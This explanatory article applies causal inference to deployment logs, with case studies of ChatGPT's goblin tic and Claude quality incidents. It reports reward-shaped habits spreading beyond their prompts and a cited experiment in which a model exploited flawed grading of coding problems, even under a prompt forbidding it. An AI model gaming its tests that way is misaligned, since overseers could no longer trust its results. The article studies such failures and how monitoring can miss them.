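# Inferring the causes of harmful AI outputs from incomplete and noisy deployment logs

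## What deployment logs record and what a causal claim requires

A deployment log, also called telemetry, is a running AI service's record of its own use: user requests, model responses, the settings in force, user ratings and errors. Companies watch these logs for harmful or unwanted outputs, but finding such an output is often easier than explaining it. The cause may be a new version of the model, a change to its instructions, a faulty server, or a change in who uses the service and what they ask for, and several of these can happen in the same week.

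Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with questions of this kind. It developed in medicine and economics, where researchers often have records but no experiment, and its methods apply fairly directly to AI services. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that many everyday decisions in building language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) are causal questions, and that developers often answer them from logs that earlier versions of the system happened to produce. Such logs have gaps and errors, and even a perfect log would record only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise.

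### From request to record

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe with alcohol, and the answer is dangerously wrong. The service had put a system prompt, a set of instructions the user does not see, in front of the question. It may also have chosen between several models, and it had set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. Any of these could have contributed to the error, and a log may not record them all. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured how users react when a model refuses a request, using two collections of real conversations. One, WildChat, stores the temperature for every message. The other, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from a site where users could set the temperature with a slider, but nobody kept the values.

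In a large service, a single request also passes through different machines, which keep separate records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. The report draws on workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025.

Whether the conversation can be analyzed also depends on who sent it. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, chats stay in storage even when users opt out of having OpenAI train on them. Analysts may still never see them. OpenAI's Signals statistics on how people use ChatGPT exclude users who have opted out of training, users who give an age under 18, and banned accounts. According to the notes to the data, they also exclude messages from business customers, so a wrong answer to a nurse on a hospital's account would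 not be counted.

The company samples 100,000 of the remaining messages each month. That is enough to measure how many people ask about cooking, but a fault that affects one message in a million would appear in the sample only once every ten months on average.

Services may also cut off the text of a record beyond some length. This can remove the harmful passage, or keep it and remove the earlier turn that provoked it. Records that stop before the event of interest pose the same problem. Kireyev wanted to know whether users sent another message after a refusal, and had to drop one model, OpenAI's o1-mini, because every WildChat conversation with it ends at the second turn.

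Redaction removes personal details. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters took out phone numbers, email addresses and ZIP codes before the researchers received the data. This matters little for a study of writing habits, but an investigator who suspects that the model fails in one region, or on prompts with long strings of digits, may have lost the evidence. Some filters remove flagged content altogether. The public release of WildChat omits material that a moderation tool flagged. Kireyev found most of the information about refusals in that material, and therefore used a restricted version of the dataset.

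Logs also lose records over time as providers delete them. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless legal or security reasons require keeping it. For customers who use Claude through the API, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* describes automatic deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for special contracts, the law and policy enforcement. Under the consumer rules in *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic also removes deleted conversations within 30 days, but if automated systems flag a conversation as a violation of the usage policy, it keeps the conversation for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven. It keeps data attached to user feedback for five years. An investigator who starts a year later may therefore find flagged and rated conversations over-represented, and one who starts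 after three years may find scores for conversations whose text has been deleted.

The last step is labelling. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a classifier, now usually another language model, labels each one as harmful or harmless, work or leisure, refusal or compliance. The analyst often receives little besides these labels. OpenAI notes that researchers in the Signals project did not view the raw text of users' messages.

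### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write a causal claim in terms of potential outcomes. Let A be the suspected cause, such as the model version that answered a request, and let Y be the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 otherwise. Y(a) is the outcome the request would have had if the service had set A to a, and Y(a′) is the outcome it would have had under the alternative a′. If a is the new version and a′ is the old one, the effect of the new version on the painkiller question is Y(a) − Y(a′). The effect is 1 if the new version would give a harmful answer and the old version would give a safe one.

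Nobody can observe that difference, because the service answered the question once, with one version. An analyst can hope to learn its average over the whole population of requests, written E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]. A value of 0.03 would mean that moving every request from the old version to the new one produces three more harmful answers per hundred requests. Averaging also handles the element of chance in each Y(a), which arises because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

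A log gives the average outcome among the requests that the new version handled, E[Y | A = a], and the corresponding average for the old version. These averages are over different requests, whereas the causal quantity compares the same requests under two settings.

### Confounding and the router

Frauen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a router, a component that sends each query to one of several models to balance quality against cost. A router may well send harder queries to the larger model. Hard queries go wrong more often whichever model handles them, so a plain comparison of logged results can make the larger model look worse than the smaller one even if it is better on every type of query. Difficulty is a confounder here because it influences both the choice of model, which is the suspected cause, and the outcome.

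Some invented numbers give an idea of how large the distortion can be. Each model handles 1,000 queries, with harmful answers as follows.

| Queries | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Easy | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| All | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

On hard queries the larger model is ten percentage points better and on easy ones two points better, yet in total it appears 7.2 points worse. If the log records difficulty, an analyst can repair this. Half of the 2,000 queries are hard, so one takes each model's rates on hard and on easy queries and averages them with equal weight. That gives 11% for the larger model and 17% for the smaller, so choosing the larger model prevents six harmful answers per hundred. In symbols, with X for difficulty,

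E[Y(a)] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x).

The formula holds if nothing else influences both the choice of model and the outcome within each level of X, and if each model handled some queries at every level of X. Without those queries, there is no rate to average. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for this adjustment in real routing.

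Inferring causes from logs is even harder when users choose the model themselves. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, selects a model known for it, and then rates its summaries more favourably. The log doesn't record the reader's taste, which influences both the choice of model and the rating.

### Identification and estimation

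A causal effect is identified if the stated assumptions and an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would determine a single value for it. Estimation is the separate task of approximating that value from the data at hand.

Without the difficulty column, the invented log is not enough to identify the larger model's effect on harm. It shows only a harm rate of 16.4% for the larger model and 9.2% for the smaller one, and at least two explanations would produce the same log. The router may send more of the hard queries to the larger model, while the model itself lowers harm by six points. Or the router may ignore difficulty, and the larger model raises harm by 7.2 points.

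Collecting more data would not reveal which story is right. With 1,000 queries per model, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4.3 to 10.1 points. With 100,000 per model, it narrows to between 6.9 and 7.5, around an estimate of 7.2. But if the first story is right, the true value is −6.

Frauen and colleagues make the same point about using a language model to judge quality. If the judge is biased towards long responses, and there are no unbiased human labels to compare with its scores, judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. An analyst may still be able to narrow the true value to a range when the data cannot determine it exactly. This approach is called partial identification, and the limits of the range are called bounds.

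### What random assignment does

Random assignment removes confounding because a coin toss is unrelated to anything that could influence the outcome. If a coin decides which model answers each of the invented queries, each model gets about 500 hard and 500 easy ones. The larger model produces about 100 + 10 = 110 harmful answers and the smaller about 150 + 20 = 170, so the plain comparison correctly gives 11% against 17% without a difficulty column. The coin also balances users' tastes, the time of day and factors nobody thought of, apart from chance differences that shrink as the experiment grows. Formally, A is independent of the potential outcomes, so E[Y | A = a] equals E[Y(a)]. Companies call such an experiment on live users an A/B test.

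In the setting that Jin and Syrgkanis study, an unrecorded trait of the user affects both choice and rating, so only randomisation produces unconfounded outcomes, however many logs are available. But experiments disrupt the service, so they tend to stay small. Some would also be hard to justify. Kireyev points out that testing a refusal policy means deliberately complying with risky requests that the model would otherwise decline, and that a company that rents access to another firm's model cannot adjust its refusals.

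A model sampled at a temperature above zero may refuse a request once and answer a near-identical one another time. Kireyev treats this chance variation as a natural experiment and compares what the users did next. Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, Kireyev found that a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 17.4 percentage points for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no distinguishable effect.

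This reading assumes that once two prompts match in content and risk score, nothing else drives both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. The assumption would fail if the matching missed a phrase meant to trick the model past its safeguards. It is fairly credible for WildChat, because almost every conversation ran at the same temperature. It is weaker for LMSYS-Chat-1M, because users who changed the temperature may also be more likely to persist.

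Random assignment determines only which version each request gets. Records that are later lost or mislabeled by a classifier weaken an experiment, as they do any other analysis of the logs.

### Missing records

Records are missing completely at random when every record is equally likely to be lost. This happens, for example, when a service keeps a random 1% of requests. The sample then resembles the full set of requests, apart from random variation.

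Data are missing at random when the chance of loss varies but depends only on information the log does hold, such as the day a user sent a message. The logging system behind the Signals sample changed over time, so some days would be over- or underrepresented without a correction. Because the log includes each message's date, OpenAI weights the messages so that each day counts in proportion to its actual traffic. The correction is minor, with no weight above 1.5.

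Records are missing not at random when the loss depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. User ratings are an example. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in the NIST workshops who said that people are likely to ignore pop-up surveys, or to respond only if they are unhappy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 replies are bad, that half of the users who get a bad reply rate it, and that one in twenty of the other users rate theirs. The service collects 50 negative ratings and 45 positive ones, so the failure rate among rated replies is 53%, while the true rate is 10%. Weighting by date or country would not correct this, because the weights would have to depend on how satisfied the users who gave no rating were.

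Whether data are missing at random can depend on what the log records. Frauen and colleagues mention annotators who are less likely to rate difficult or lengthy examples. If length were the only reason, the ratings would be missing at random, because length is easy to record. Difficulty often goes unrecorded, so ratings missing because of it may not be missing at random. Telling these cases apart would require the missing values, so the analyst has to argue from knowledge of how the gaps arose. Deleted chats and banned accounts deserve suspicion because people may delete conversations that embarrass them, and companies ban accounts over what their owners asked for. Both exclusions can remove the outputs that an investigation of harm is looking for.

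### Wrong records

The records that survive may still be wrong. Under classical error, the recorded value is the true value plus noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the true value or to anything else in the analysis. For example, a clock might record response times as slightly too high or too low at random. Classical error in the outcome makes an estimate less precise. Classical error in the suspected cause is worse because, in a simple regression, it pulls the estimated effect towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation.

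Misclassification is error in a yes-or-no label such as harmful or not harmful. It cannot be classical, because the label of a truly harmful output can only be wrong in one direction. It is measured by sensitivity, the share of truly harmful outputs that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. In the router example, the true rates are 11% for the larger model and 17% for the smaller one. A hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% for both models would flag 13.25% of the larger model's answers and 17.75% of the smaller one's, reducing the measured difference from 6 percentage points to 4.5.

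Measuring a classifier's sensitivity and specificity requires a set of carefully checked outputs, and Rao and colleagues report that such reference labels are scarce for deployed systems. The two classifiers Kireyev used to detect refusals agreed on 89% of first responses, but agreement can't replace reference labels because both classifiers could be wrong about the same response.

Differential error is error that depends on the suspected cause. Suppose a terse model and a wordy model each give harmful answers 10% of the time. A classifier that misses more harm in long texts catches 90% of the harmful answers from the terse model and 60% of those from the wordy one, with no false alarms. It flags 9% of the terse model's answers and 6% of the wordy model's, so the wordy model looks three percentage points safer than the terse one when they are equally harmful. Randomly assigning which model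 answers does not remove this error, because the classifier still misses more harm in long answers.

Adjusting for a confounder that is measured with error can remove only part of the bias. Suppose a classifier guesses the difficulty of each query in the router log and is correct 80% of the time for both hard and easy queries. Adjusting for its guesses reduces the larger model's apparent excess of harm from 7.2 points to 3.7, but the larger model actually lowers harm by six points. An analyst who reported controlling for difficulty would be accurate in a sense but would still have the sign of the effect wrong.

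### Questions to ask of every case

The same five questions apply to cases as different as ChatGPT's goblin habit, overlapping faults in Claude, truncated traces in the OpenTelemetry logging system, counts of rare harms in Claude conversations, and privacy noise in a Facebook dataset. They also apply to user ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o update, deleted chats in the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI, emotional use of ChatGPT, advertising experiments at Facebook, and the replay of logged conversations with a different model.

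- What was the suspected cause? A log may hold it directly, or hold only a stand-in such as the date of a software release, when other things may have changed too.
- What was the outcome, and could it have appeared before the record stopped?
- What was missing, and could the loss have depended on the outcome?
- What was mislabelled? Here it matters most whether the error rate differed between the groups under comparison.
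- What intervention was available? It might be an A/B test, an ablation (removing one component at a time and measuring what changes), or replay, which means feeding a logged conversation to another model and recording its new response.

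## Tracing ChatGPT's goblin habit to a training reward

In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what followed. Staff searched the responses for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across the words a few times. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

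A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, but it doesn't show how common the word was, and OpenAI did not find the level alarming. The before-and-after comparison was also weak evidence about the cause, since people might, for example, have been asking about a new fantasy game in the same weeks. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a larger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at which parts of its traffic contained the word.

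### Splitting the traffic by personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, such as Friendly, Cynical or Nerdy, each with its own system prompt. The Nerdy prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and called for "playful use of language". OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

These two shares are enough to compare the rates, even without the number of responses. Let s be the setting's share of responses and m its share of mentions. Then

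rate ratio = (m / s) ÷ ((1 − m) / (1 − s)) = (66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

A Nerdy response was therefore about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other response, assuming that OpenAI counted each response containing the word once. If it counted every occurrence, 78 is the ratio of mentions per response, and the ratio of responses containing the word could be lower. For example, that ratio would be 26 if Nerdy responses containing the word used it three times each and other responses containing it used it once.

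Goblins could still be rare overall, even though the rate was 78 times higher in Nerdy responses than in others. If one response in a thousand mentioned a goblin, a million responses would include 25,000 Nerdy ones, 667 of them with goblins (2.7%), and 975,000 others, 333 of them with goblins (0.03%). A person trying out the model by hand could easily see none. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published before OpenAI's explanation, describes asking several GPT models, ten times each, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin. The post presents this and similar tests as evidence against an origin in training. But zero mentions in ten responses is unsurprising unless the true rate is above about a quarter, and the tests did not use the Nerdy prompt.

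OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread mentions of goblins more evenly. That is evidence against a trend affecting all users alike, but a trend among users drawn to a nerdy chatbot could still explain the uneven spread. Users picked the personality themselves, and those who picked Nerdy may have asked more often about role-playing games or folklore. Their interests would then be a confounder, much as difficulty was for the router. Running the same requests with and without the Nerdy prompt, a simple ablation, would have separated the prompt's effect from the effect of users' interests.

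The change over time helps trace the habit's cause. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* and Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* give figures from an OpenAI chart that compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 by personality.

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | Mentions relative to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 times |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 times |
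| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 times |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 times |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 times |

Mentions fell in the Efficient and Professional settings. If nearly all the traffic outside Nerdy behaved like Default, the rate ratio under GPT-5.2 was only about three (78 × 1.64 ÷ 39.8). A taste for folklore among Nerdy users could explain that ratio, but it could explain the later fortyfold rise only if those users, or their questions, had changed enormously in about three months. If the prompt's wording stayed the same, it cannot explain the rise either. Most likely, the model itself had changed.

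The Nerdy setting did not explain all of the mentions. A third came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt, and mentions had risen in most of the other settings too.

### From the logs to the training run

Mentions of goblins seemed to increase from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to adopt a personality. That training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same task, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

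OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from this training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to be higher for responses with either word in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited.

Holding the task fixed removes the main weakness of the traffic data, because a user's interest in folklore cannot explain a difference between two answers to the same question. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because a response that contains it is probably more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may have raised the reward. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the response again would test this, but OpenAI does not report doing so. The result would matter more for fixing the habit than for explaining it.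 Training reinforces whatever high-scoring responses have in common, including words that did not raise the score. But if the reward favors playfulness in general, it could produce a new tic once the goblins are gone.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. But even a small part of a reward can have a visible effect. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a trait passed from a judge to the model trained on its scores, even though the part of the reward that carried the trait made up only a few per cent of the variation in scores.

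OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, the company tracked goblin mentions during training, both with the prompt and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 1% to 10%, the rate without it might have gone from 0.01% to 0.1%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt.

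It also described how later training could reinforce such a habit. Companies reuse some of a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. If the reward has already made goblins more common, the examples contain more of them, and fine-tuning strengthens the habit even where no one rewards it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

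### Did the reward cause the goblins elsewhere?

One would expect the parallel rise if the habit had transferred, but also if something else in training had encouraged goblins under every prompt. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a comment in which the blogger Scott Alexander guessed, before OpenAI published its findings, that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. Such raters could have affected both Nerdy and ordinary conversations.

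The figures from live traffic also don't fit neatly with the parallel rise during training. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about fortyfold in the Nerdy setting but only 1.6-fold in the Default one. Both findings can be true, because the first follows a model through training and the second compares two finished models answering real users' questions. But OpenAI does not discuss the gap, and it remains unclear how much of the Default increase came from the Nerdy reward.

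A controlled experiment suggests that whether such a habit spreads to other prompts depends on what the model had learned before. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on replies that always mentioned goblins. They trained each copy under a single system prompt, then measured how often it mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed largely confined to it, with a mention rate 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the other prompts. The habit spread when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". One model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others.

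The same researchers also trained some models in two stages. The results below are averages over three second-stage prompts.

| Goblin training | Second-stage prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only, with no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only, with a specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, the second stage had almost no effect outside its prompt, but after the first stage it raised the rate under other prompts by more than 20 points. Similarly, if GPT-5.1 already had a mild goblin habit in ordinary conversation, later Nerdy training could have amplified it everywhere. In that case the reward would explain why the habit spread, but something else would have started it.

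Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins by example, whereas OpenAI used a reward, and its models are far larger. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, on coding problems with a flaw in the automatic grading. The model learned to exploit the flaw, and did so in 49.8% of its answers under the programmer's prompt used in training, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. So a rewarded behaviour can spread well beyond the prompt under which a model learned it.

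The retirement of the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 came closer to an experiment on live traffic. If the setting caused the whole excess of goblins among its users, withdrawing it should have removed about 66% of all mentions. If those users liked asking about goblins, most of the mentions should have continued under whatever personality they chose next. OpenAI reports a drop in mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributes it to the retirement. No comparison group kept the setting, so another change in the same week could have contributed, but a clear drop counts against the explanation based on users' interests. It is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because the retirement removed a prompt and did not change the trained model.

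GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit did not require the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI says it started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The habit could have come from the reward or the fine-tuning examples, either of which would fit OpenAI's account, or from a source that nobody had identified.

Finding creature words in the fine-tuning data does not prove that the examples containing them caused the goblin habit. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove unwanted habits from OLMo, an open model, by deleting the training examples that seemed responsible and retraining. One habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words, but deleting 10% of the documents, chosen by several methods, barely affected the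 habit. If the goblin habit is similar, filtering out creature words would not be enough to remove it.

OpenAI applied such a filter and also removed the reward that favoured goblins, so if a later model mentioned goblins less, we couldn't tell which change had worked. It was too late to do either for GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction not to mention the creatures. Codex logs are a poor guide to the model's underlying habit because they record its behaviour under that instruction. Arena, a site where people compare models, gave no such instruction, and *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena confirming that the increase also appeared in its traffic.

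One could test the reward directly by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and counting mentions of goblins in conversations that lack the Nerdy prompt. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of this kind. When the researchers removed only the suspect part of the reward and trained again, the model still learned the task's format, but the trait no longer transferred. OpenAI has strong evidence that the reward encouraged goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt. It reports no comparable training run to test its claim that the same reward caused them everywhere else, so that claim is plausible but untested.

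### Harms without a search word

Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to count, because a search for the word "goblin" labels them almost perfectly. The search is a less exact label for the habit, because some mentions are appropriate to the conversation. Suppose half of the mentions before GPT-5.1 were appropriate and their number stayed constant. The 175% rise in all mentions would then mean that inappropriate mentions had risen to 4.5 times their earlier number. The problem is worse for other creatures. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

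The logs also recorded the personality, so the company could split the traffic by it, and the habit was common enough that plenty of mentions remained after the split. If users had produced the same style by typing their own instructions, and the logs had omitted those instructions, the goblin mentions would have appeared to have no particular source.

Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that we are lucky if the next such habit is only goblins and not, for example, encouragement of suicide. A list of words can't separate replies that encourage a suicidal person from replies that offer support, so a classifier has to do it, and its mistakes can hide a pattern as clear as the one in the goblin data. Suppose 100 responses in a million are harmful, and two-thirds of them occur in a setting that handles 2.5% of traffic. A classifier that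 catches all 100 but also flags one harmless response in a thousand would flag about 92 responses in that setting and 1,008 elsewhere. The rate of harmful responses in that setting would then appear to be less than four times the rate elsewhere, when it is actually 78 times.

An investigator may not know what to ask the classifier to find. Sheahan (2026), *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, also from OpenAI, uses reasoning models to search users' responses to the model for signs of unknown faults. The goblin investigation began similarly, with complaints about something else. This approach should work best for faults that users notice. It could miss a wrong medicine dose that the model states confidently, because the user may just thank the model.

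The trigger may also be a surface feature of the prompt that no setting records, such as its phrasing or mathematical formatting. Splitting traffic by personality would miss this. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) documents behaviour with such triggers in several leading models, and introduces one tool that searches for it and another that traces it to patterns in the training data.

An auditor can also start from the reward. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) convert a reward model, the program that scores responses in training, into a written list of criteria. An auditor could check such a list for unwanted preferences before anyone trains on the scores, without guessing which words to search for.

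Retraining can test a suspected cause, whatever method suggested it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, represents a change in behaviour and each training example as lists of numbers taken from the model's internal activity, and looks for examples that match the change. Goodfire's researchers then edit the dataset and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour changes. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, describes how Goodfire used that data to trace a decline in safety to individual examples and then tested targeted changes. Only OpenAI could do the same with ChatGPT, because outsiders don't have the training data or the rewards.

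## Overlapping faults in Claude and limited access to conversations

Users complained in August 2025, and again in March 2026, that Claude's answers had got worse. Unlike OpenAI in the goblin case, Anthropic had no telltale word to search for. Each time, its engineers eventually found three separate causes that overlapped or came soon after one another.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

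Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the earlier incident. All three causes were faults in the infrastructure that runs the models, and the models had not changed.

| Fault | Active | Affected requests | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 to September 4, later on some platforms | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (August 31) | Worse answers in general |
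| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Faulty word selection | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) | Some to Haiku 3.5, probably also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out |

The misrouting bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for unusually long ones. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change made this much more common. Anthropic gives the share of requests that were misrouted, but not the rate of bad answers on either kind of server, and it does not explain why the long-request servers gave worse answers.

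The corruption bug was easier to recognise, since a model that is working correctly almost never puts a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. Engineers rolled back the faulty configuration on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to their pre-release checks.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software then picks one of the likelier words at random. The word-selection bug affected this step on Google's TPU chips, where Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the likeliest words. Under certain conditions, that method returned completely wrong results. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the best word sometimes went missing and added a workaround, which also hid this deeper flaw. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause, and this exposed the flaw. A list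 of recent changes would have led an investigator to the August rewrite, and undoing it did help, but the list would not have revealed the older flaw in the approximate method.

Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so an engineer who repeated a user's prompt and got a good answer learned little. A short program that triggered the error on demand confirmed the bug. Anthropic notes that the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

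That is strong evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't establish which models the bug affected. For Opus 3, Anthropic relied on user reports that matched the symptoms. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also revised its public account. On September 9 its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs, one of them affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12, and its postmortem five days later listed three bugs.

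### How partial exposure dilutes a fault

Even in the worst hour, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers. An average over all requests therefore moved much less than the quality of the misrouted ones. Suppose, with invented rates, that 5% of answers are normally bad and that misrouting raises this to 15%. If a share f of requests goes astray, the overall rate is

(1 − f) × 5% + f × 15% = 5% + f × 10 percentage points.

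At 0.8% exposure the overall rate is 5.08%, and at 16% it is 6.6%.

An analyst would need about 1.2 million correctly labelled answers from before the fault, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 5.08% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise to 6.6% would take about 3,300 from each period. But an analyst who knows which server handled each request can compare misrouted requests with the others, which takes only about 140 of each. If the normal rate also drifts from week to week, say between 4.8% and 5.2%, no amount of data will let a before-and-after comparison distinguish the rise to 5.08% from that drift.

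Complaints are diluted in the same way. In this example, misrouted requests produce 2.4% of bad answers at first (0.8% × 15% ÷ 5.08%) and 36% at the peak. An engineer who read a hundred justified complaints in early August would have found two or three that involved the bug.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. If 1,000 users send 100 requests each and 800 of those requests are misrouted independently, about 55% of users are affected at least once, most of them only once or twice. If the 800 misrouted requests instead come in runs of 20, at most 40 users are affected, and each can expect three bad answers in a run instead of one. Those users and the rest would then have good reason to disagree about whether Claude had got worse. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's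 coding agent, during the incident had at least one message misrouted.

### What the engineers could see

Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not reported as feedback. The engineers therefore had few examples from which to reproduce a fault, and those came from users who chose to complain. The company's standard evaluations also failed to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

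Anthropic also tests changes on small "canary" groups before a wider release, but these groups are poor at detecting a fault that affects only a small share of requests. At the invented rates, 10,000 requests would normally produce about 500 bad answers, give or take 22 by chance, and misrouting 0.8% of requests would add eight.

Some of the analysis did not require reading anyone's conversation, because a server log can show where a request went without showing its text. Take the shares from the example, in which misrouted requests are 2.4% of bad answers and 0.8% of all requests. The formula that gave the rate ratio for goblins gives

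(2.4 / 0.8) ÷ (97.6 / 99.2) ≈ 3,

which is the true ratio of 15% to 5%. Epidemiologists use similar reasoning in case-control studies, where they compare the past exposures of sick and healthy people. With complaints in place of bad answers, the calculation works if users are equally likely to report a bad answer from either kind of server. Someone also has to suspect the servers in the first place, and Anthropic says it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes.

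### Three product changes in spring 2026

The complaints of March and April 2026 concerned Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to changes in the software around the model. Developers who called the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

| Change | In force | Models | Symptoms |
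|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting because some users had waited so long for an answer that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort reduced intelligence slightly and saved a lot of time. Users disagreed about the trade-off, and the company reversed the change.

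The deletion bug came from a change meant to cut costs. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the text the service had stored for reuse. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. Grouping complaints by symptom would therefore not have grouped them by cause, because this bug produced two kinds of complaint that looked unrelated, and all three changes led people to say that Claude had got worse.

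Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard for staff to reproduce. One, on message queuing, ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. In terms of potential outcomes, the bug's real effect under users' conditions almost disappeared under the testers' conditions. A failed reproduction counts against a suspected cause only if the test matches the users' conditions in everything that could alter the effect. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

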